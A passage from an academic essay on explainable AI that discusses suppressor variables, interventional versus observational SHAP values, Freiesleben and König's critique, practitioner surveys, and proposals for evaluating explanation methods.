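But the defence works only if nobody claims that an explanation shows more than its formula calculates. A vendor who tells a regulator that LIME shows what a model bases its decisions on has made a false claim, and it helps the regulator little to hear that the calculation was correct. Freiesleben and König also don't prove their remark that nobody can fool all methods all the time. They do accept that the attacks show how hard explanations are to interpret, and they recommend using several methods.

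### A correct weight that misleads

An explanation can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Haufe and colleagues construct an example in which the outcome *Y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model predicts it from two features:

*X*₁ = *Y* + *H*₁ and *X*₂ = *H*₂

The noise terms *H*₁ and *H*₂ have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *c*. On its own, *X*₂ contains no information about the outcome. But it helps the model estimate the noise in *X*₁ and subtract it, which makes *X*₂ a suppressor variable. The weights of the best linear model satisfy

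*w*₂/*w*₁ = −*c* · *s*₁/*s*₂

Haufe and colleagues illustrate this with variances of 0.8 and 0.5. If the correlation is 0.8, the ratio is −0.8 × √(0.8/0.5) ≈ −1.01, so the feature unrelated to the outcome has a weight about as large as that of the feature that carries the signal. Including it reduces the best model's error rate from about 13% with *X*₁ alone to about 3%. Measuring the features in other units would change the ratio but could not make it zero.

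The weight correctly describes the model, since raising the entered value of *X*₂ by one lowers the model's score about as much as raising *X*₁ by one increases it. But it would be wrong to infer that *X*₂ is related to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading. A doctor who saw a large negative weight on age might wrongly conclude that older people are less likely to have the disease. LIME, SHAP, permutation feature importance and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to features unrelated to the outcome.

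Freiesleben and König advise researchers to state what they are explaining (the explanandum), which settles part of the dispute. The weight on age helps explain the model's prediction, but not who gets the disease. Freiesleben and König also ask researchers to state what they are using to explain it (the explanans), and they list the model's inputs separately from the real-world predictors those inputs represent.

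In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, *X*₁ = *Y* − *X*₂, and the best model adds the two features to recover *Y*. Editing only the entered value of *X*₂ changes the model's output. But if *X*₂ changes in the world, *X*₁ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, and the output stays the same. The output therefore depends on the entered value of *X*₂ but not on the quantity that value records.

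Haufe and colleagues argue that people who want to check a model, make discoveries or choose interventions need to know how features relate to the outcome, which they cannot learn from explanations of the model alone. This is clearly right for discoveries, and it also applies to some questions about the model. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be using sex to predict performance, or it may be removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature. An auditor can tell which only by knowing how the features are related in the data.

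*Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about watermarks in images. A network may use a watermark as a shortcut or merely to cancel noise, and feature attributions alone cannot distinguish the two cases. "Correcting" a network that only uses the watermark to cancel noise could reduce its accuracy with no benefit.

### Explanations from impossible inputs

The attack on LIME and SHAP worked because both methods query the model on unrealistic data. Permutation feature importance does this whenever features are correlated. Suppose that everyone in a bank's data started work at 20. Model A scores applicants by their age, and model B by their years of work plus 20. The models agree about every real applicant, but not after the analyst shuffles the column with years of work:

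| Applicant | Age | Years of work | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, real | 22 | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| Older, real | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Younger, after shuffling | 22 | 40 | 22 | 60 |
| Older, after shuffling | 60 | 2 | 60 | 22 |

From impossible cases, such as a 22-year-old who has worked for 40 years, the analyst would conclude that years of work are irrelevant to model A and crucial to model B. Freiesleben and König compare querying a model on inputs this far from its training data to asking a five-year-old about algebraic topology, where you may get an answer but it won't help much.

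Others defend such queries as "true to the model". The phrase comes from Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, who compare two versions of SHAP. To divide the credit for a prediction, SHAP has to estimate what the model would output if it knew only a set *S* of the features:

- The interventional version computes *E*[*f*(*X*) | do(*X_S* = *x_S*)]. It fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones, so a 22-year-old may receive 40 years of work.
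- The observational version computes *E*[*f*(*X*) | *X_S* = *x_S*]. It fills them in from cases that fit the known ones, so a 22-year-old receives two years.

The observational version avoids using impossible people, but it can credit features the model doesn't use. For model A, it would divide the credit equally between age and years of work. Chen and colleagues found that it gave importance to body mass index in a mortality model that did not include that feature.

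"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the application. For a model of loan defaults, Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by importance and replaced them one by one with their average values. The predicted risk fell faster with the interventional ranking. This test somewhat favoured the interventional version, because replacing one feature while leaving the others alone is close to what that version calculates. It also measured predicted risk, not whether applicants would repay. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40.

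Chen and colleagues consider fidelity to the model the best choice for most uses of explainable AI. Freiesleben and König, by contrast, think people usually want to know how a model behaves where it is supposed to be competent. They make an exception for debugging and robustness checks, where a developer may want to know what the model does with strange inputs. Researchers still disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts Janzing and colleagues, who recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, with Aas and colleagues, who reject it for risk management because it can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

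The exception probably also needs to cover some audits for discrimination. An auditor who used only the realistic applicants in the table could not discover that model A decides by age and model B does not. The difference would matter to a 50-year-old applicant who had only recently started work. But realistic inputs work better against the attack by Slack and colleagues, whose classifier gives biased outputs except when the data look artificial. An auditor therefore has reason to use both realistic and unrealistic inputs.

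### When an explanation supports a claim about the world

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, König, Molnar and a co-author, 2022) distinguishes auditing a model from using it for scientific inference. An auditor distrusts the model, checks it against known facts or norms, and may examine how it behaves on unrealistic inputs. A scientist wants to use the model to learn about the world, and should do so only after audits have shown that it deserves some trust.

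They illustrate inference with an imaginary researcher, Laura, who uses real data on Portuguese students to study how grades in Portuguese relate to grades in mathematics. Her neural network predicts mathematics grades from all the recorded features, with a mean squared error of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a linear model that uses the Portuguese grade alone. She proceeds in five steps:

1. She states the question formally. She wants *E*[*Y* | *X_p*], the expected mathematics grade *Y* for a given Portuguese grade *X_p*.
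2. She checks that a perfect predictor *m* could answer it. It could, because *E*[*Y* | *X_p*] = *E*[*m*(*X*) | *X_p*].
3. She chooses an explanation method that performs this calculation on her own model. It averages the predictions for students who have a given Portuguese grade.
4. She estimates the average from data, adding copies of students with their Portuguese grade moved by up to three points, since grades are noisy.
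5. She calculates how uncertain the result is.

Laura finds a clear relationship for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, on a scale from 0 to 20. Outside that range she has few students, and the uncertainty is large. The averaging in step 3 keeps her answer about the world. Giving every student each possible grade in turn, regardless of their other features, would have created unrealistic students. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this acceptable for an audit but not for inference.

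Her result is still only an association, so she would need a causal model to learn whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve mathematics grades. Her estimate of the total uncertainty also assumes that the learning algorithm finds the right model on average, which she cannot test. But the fifth step gives a clear sense in which an explanation can be wrong, since an estimate can differ from the quantity the method is supposed to measure.

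The same approach handles the suppressor variable correctly. The calculation in step 3 gives the same expected outcome for every value of *X*₂, because *X*₂ is unrelated to *Y*. How much *X*₂ helps prediction is a different question, and the predictions would be much worse without it. Both answers are true of the world. *cc-Shapley* (2026) traces this to the causal structure, in which *X*₁ depends on both the outcome and the noise, so *X*₂ becomes informative about the outcome once *X*₁ is known.

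People who receive only a list of scores cannot know which of these questions they can use the scores to answer. Freiesleben and König therefore want every new method to come with instructions for interpreting its output. The method's inventors should state when the output has a clear meaning, how the method's settings affect it, what high, negative and near-zero values mean, which actions the output can guide, and when another method would be better.

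A survey suggests that practitioners need such help. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen had difficulty explaining the results to end users, and eight had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it.

The instructions for the blood pressure model could briefly explain that the weight on age shows how the score changes if someone alters only the entered age, and that it does not show that age predicts the disease. A doctor who wants to know whether age predicts the disease should compare how common the disease is among patients of different ages.

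## How the field has responded

Some researchers have cited *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, and others have reached similar conclusions without citing it. Researchers can agree with a critique without changing how they work, so these responses don't show whether people now develop and use explanation methods differently.

### Citations and parallel arguments

Engineers often replace a slow computer simulation, such as one of air flowing past a wing, with a machine learning model that imitates it using much less computation. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) survey ways of explaining these "surrogate models". They cite Freiesleben and König and adopt their rule that the purpose comes before the benchmark. The rule suits engineers because they may want to know which variables matter most across all designs, or why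 one particular design fails, and these questions need different methods. Engineers can also check an explanation by changing an input and rerunning the original simulation. A bank can't test in this way how a customer would have fared with a higher income.

Haufe and colleagues cite the paper only in passing, in a list of critiques of XAI, and do not discuss its argument.

Biecek and Samek published their five fallacies at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024, a year after Freiesleben and König's paper. Both pairs reject the search for a single best method and the insistence on user studies. But Biecek and Samek do not cite the earlier paper, so the overlap is not evidence of influence. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not cite it either, and neither does *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a much more radical critique. All three papers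 cite Rudin's attack on black-box explanations, which also influenced Freiesleben and König, so common sources may explain some of the agreement.

### What researchers and practitioners do

Moshkovitz and colleagues supply some of the figures that Freiesleben and König lacked. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers, mostly from 2023 and 2024, from three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method and 56% tested faithfulness. Only 11% claimed to define interpretability or explainability formally, and 11% claimed to have run a user study.

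These figures support the complaint that researchers produce methods without defining what the methods should achieve. They fit less well with the complaint that researchers name no purpose, because 76% of the papers claimed to show a concrete benefit, such as finding a model's faults. However, Moshkovitz and colleagues used the language model only to record what each paper claimed, not to judge whether the claims were sound.

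They checked the model by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and their answers matched the model's on 22 (88%). With so few questions, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Mistakes matter most for the rarer findings. If the model had wrongly reported a user study in one in ten of the papers without one, nearly all of the reported 11% would be errors. The sample is also broader than the work Freiesleben and König criticise, since half the papers claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by design and only a quarter about post-hoc explanation.

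Comparing two successive years of each conference gives a first, rough look at change over time:

| Share of papers claiming | NeurIPS, 2023 to 2024 | ICML, 2023 to 2024 | ICLR, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new method as the main contribution | 75% to 80% | 76% to 75% | 75% to 80% |
| A formal definition | 7% to 7% | 16% to 10% | 14% to 11% |
| A user study | 11% to 11% | 11% to 9% | 11% to 11% |
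| A test of faithfulness | 49% to 52% | 58% to 53% | 63% to 61% |

There is no sign of the change Freiesleben and König wanted, but it is too early to expect one. Researchers submitted the 2023 papers before the critique appeared, and many of those who published in 2024 had probably chosen their projects by then. Moshkovitz and colleagues also looked at 2025 papers from a computer vision conference and a computational linguistics conference. About a fifth of those papers reported user studies, but the higher figure does not show a trend because the two conferences serve different research communities from the earlier papers.

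The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Twenty-four used feature attribution, the most popular approach, and together they named 16 different methods. Eighteen people had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only ten because rigorous research supported it.

Fifteen of the 34 respondents did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same number had compared explanations with expert knowledge, although a faithful explanation can disagree with that knowledge. Only four had run a user study. Yet 26 said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately.

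These answers can all be true. A developer may find a real fault by following up on a heatmap without knowing whether it was accurate. But people can also feel helped by an explanation they have misread. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues in which some data scientists were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused. They also warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. The survey had few participants, 24 of them from universities, so it can show that these problems exist but not how common they are in industry.

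Some changes in practice may also go unpublished. Biecek and Samek suggest that companies may keep methods for finding faults in models secret because these methods give them a competitive advantage.

### More methods or firmer foundations

Biecek and Samek divide the field into two cultures, RED XAI and BLUE XAI. RED XAI serves developers and researchers who want to explore a model, debug it or learn from it. BLUE XAI serves customers, patients and other end users, and focuses on trust, ethics and legal rights. The colours allude to computer security, where a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it. Biecek and Samek examined widely cited surveys from 2023 and found that most concentrated on end users. They argue that researchers have neglected developers.

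Biecek and Samek go beyond Freiesleben and König's general demand for a purpose by saying which purposes deserve more work. But they list faithfulness as the desired quality of explanations for developers and simplicity for end users, a split that does not serve people who contest a decision. A refused loan applicant who suspects age discrimination needs both qualities, because a simple explanation that misstates the bank's grounds would not show her what to contest.

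Biecek and Samek also think that RED XAI needs many more methods, since each shows a different side of a model. They want researchers to explore models without knowing in advance what they will find. One of their examples is a 2023 study by Felix Wong and colleagues, who used explanations of a deep learning model to discover a new structural class of antibiotics. Freiesleben and König's rule is hard to apply here, because a goal as open as finding something unexpected does not determine which benchmark to use. Researchers can still test what they find, for instance by trying a proposed drug in the laboratory, but only after the exploration.

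Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to prioritize foundations over new methods, though they do not ask for a pause. They answer several objections. One is that existing methods are too flawed to build a theory on, so researchers should discard them and try others. They reply that foundations include the goals and tests by which researchers would judge future methods, as well as theorems about current ones. Another is that quick, informal methods help practitioners now. They agree but expect clear principles to save more effort in the long run.

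The most serious objection comes from the history of deep learning, where engineers found what worked long before anyone could explain why. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that those engineers could clearly see progress because predictions measurably improved. They argue that XAI has no equivalent signal, so further methods are more likely to add to the confusion.

This answer works well where researchers have no agreed measure of success, but it is weaker for debugging. A team can plant known faults in a model and count how many of them developers find with each method. Methods could then improve by trial and error, much as predictive models did. Whether researchers can develop methods before settling the foundations therefore depends on what the methods are for. This conclusion is closer to Freiesleben and König's position than to the view that foundations always take priority over methods.

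Moshkovitz and colleagues also largely exempt research on the inner workings of models when its main aim is scientific understanding. Freiesleben and König do not accept knowledge for its own sake as a purpose and allow no such exemption.

### From people's needs to tests

Haufe and colleagues propose a procedure for developing explanation methods:

1. Find out what information users and other stakeholders need.
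2. Turn those needs into formal requirements and a precisely stated problem.
3. Design a method that solves the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on data with a suitable ground truth.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

Haufe and colleagues follow the same order as Freiesleben and König but demand more mathematics. They want a formal standard of correctness for each use, where Freiesleben and König would sometimes settle for qualitative evaluation. Haufe and colleagues recognise that nobody can prove mathematically that a formal requirement captures what people wanted, so they recommend that experts from several disciplines agree on the requirement, drawing on interviews and questionnaires.

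One requirement they propose is the statistical association property, which a method has if it gives importance to a feature *X* only when *X* is statistically related to the outcome *Y*. The Pattern method achieves this in their examples by relating a linear model to each feature separately, so it gives no importance to suppressor variables.

Haufe and colleagues' own examples show why even this requirement depends on the purpose. They describe a developer who wants to identify every feature a model uses in order to remove the rest. A method with the property would assign no importance to a suppressor variable, so the developer would remove it and make the model less accurate. A scientist looking for features related to a disease, however, would want the method to assign that variable no importance.

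In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) pay more attention to the people and organisations involved. They distinguish five goals: encouraging people to adopt a system, justifying single decisions, revealing faulty reasoning, improving models, and long-term learning. Developers, managers, regulators and affected people may have incompatible needs, as when a regulator requires detail but a customer prefers brevity. The standard should also depend on context, and be higher for a lender deciding on credit than for a company choosing which advertisement to show.

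Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, meaning the person's understanding of how something behaves. This seems to revive the belief that explanations should be intuitive. If a doctor expects a network to look at tumours, a heatmap that highlights a hospital's stamp will not fit her mental model, although it is the one she most needs to see. But Martens and colleagues also count unfaithful explanations as bad, and they object to a conflict with the user's mental model when the reason for it is unclear. The doctor could therefore receive the surprising heatmap along with an explanation of why it is surprising.

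Martens and colleagues add dangers that are missing from Freiesleben and König's list of misconceptions. An approximate version of SHAP may identify different important features for the same applicant when run twice with different random numbers. An explanation may also expose personal or commercially sensitive information, even if it is faithful and serves its purpose.

Moshkovitz and colleagues turn their proposals into a checklist for authors and reviewers:

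- The paper defines its goal precisely, in terms of the intended use and the people concerned.
- An experiment could prove its main claim wrong.
- It tests faithfulness in a way that matches the goal, and does not treat a picture as proof.
- It describes a concrete application, not a vague benefit such as "helps trust".
- It evaluates the method with people in the intended setting.

Freiesleben and König would welcome most of this, but they reject the idea that every XAI paper needs human participants. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that a single paper may not satisfy every item. When a study with people is impossible, they would allow an automated measure if researchers have shown that it predicts how well people perform the task. For example, a measure of stability would count only if people did the task better with more stable explanations.

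Moshkovitz and colleagues also ask what people can do with an explanation. A developer can retrain a model that relies on the wrong feature, but a doctor who notices the same fault may have no authority to change anything. Thirteen of the 34 people they surveyed had trouble fitting explanations into their existing work. They want researchers to specify who may change which part of a system and how feedback reaches it. This takes the idea of purpose further than Freiesleben and König do.

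### Repair or replacement

Afroogh and colleagues, a large group that includes Stefan Haufe, want to replace post-hoc explanations meant to give end users justified trust, rather than repair them. They propose four lines of work. Experts in each field would test and certify the outputs of AI systems. Philosophers and scientists would work out when those outputs count as knowledge. Professionals such as doctors would pass on verified results in a form that suits each group of users. Developers would continue to analyse models with methods such as LIME and SHAP, but would stop presenting the results as explanations of real-world events.

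Freiesleben and König's case includes a logical argument against explaining a model with a simpler one. If the simpler model is faithful and complete, they argue, the original is no longer a black box and needs no separate explanation. If it is not, people need another model to explain how the first two are related, and so on without end.

Neither half of this argument is convincing. An exact copy of a neural network would be faithful and complete, but no easier to understand. A partial explanation can also be useful without a further model, as long as people know what it leaves out. Like Rudin's similar argument, this one has little force against counterfactual explanations.

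Afroogh and colleagues' evidence from experiments is stronger. They cite a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. Afroogh and colleagues also cite a study in which people trusted a system about as much after empty "placebo" explanations as after real ones. These results are good reason not to judge explanations by the trust they produce, a practice Freiesleben and König also oppose.

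Afroogh and colleagues argue that having experts check explanations before users see them would not rescue XAI, because an expert's approval cannot make an unfaithful explanation faithful and could give misinformation more authority. They compare certified AI to the painkiller acetaminophen, which doctors prescribe because trials have shown that it works, although nobody fully understands how.

The comparison works best for someone who only needs to rely on a result. An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know why, and a certificate that the model is usually right would not explain the refusal. Afroogh and colleagues say that the explanations they criticise are supposed to help people contest incorrect decisions, but expert certification gives an individual no grounds for an objection. They also admit that relying on experts could cause delays, import the biases of a profession, and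 disadvantage people who lack access to certified experts. Freiesleben and König's approach leaves room for both certification and explanations, depending on whether people need reliability or reasons.

### Language models as judges

XAI-Arena, a project from September 2026, uses language models to judge explanations on behalf of different stakeholder personas. Researchers were already simulating users by then. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 4% of papers at the three main conferences claimed to have simulated a user study, as did 14% of the explainability papers at the 2025 computational linguistics conference.

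Judging explanations from a persona's point of view improves on a benchmark that ignores who receives them, but a persona alone doesn't specify what the explanation is for. A judge playing a refused loan applicant also needs to know whether the applicant wants to seek recourse or contest the refusal.

Success in using an explanation is stronger evidence of its usefulness than a preference for it. A language model that sees only the text of an explanation cannot determine whether it is faithful, and may favor fluent writing, as people do. Researchers could test whether language models are useful judges by giving the same explanations to real developers and loan applicants. If the explanations that the models rank highest also help developers repair more faults or applicants identify more valid grounds for objection, the models would be a cheap substitute for some studies with people.
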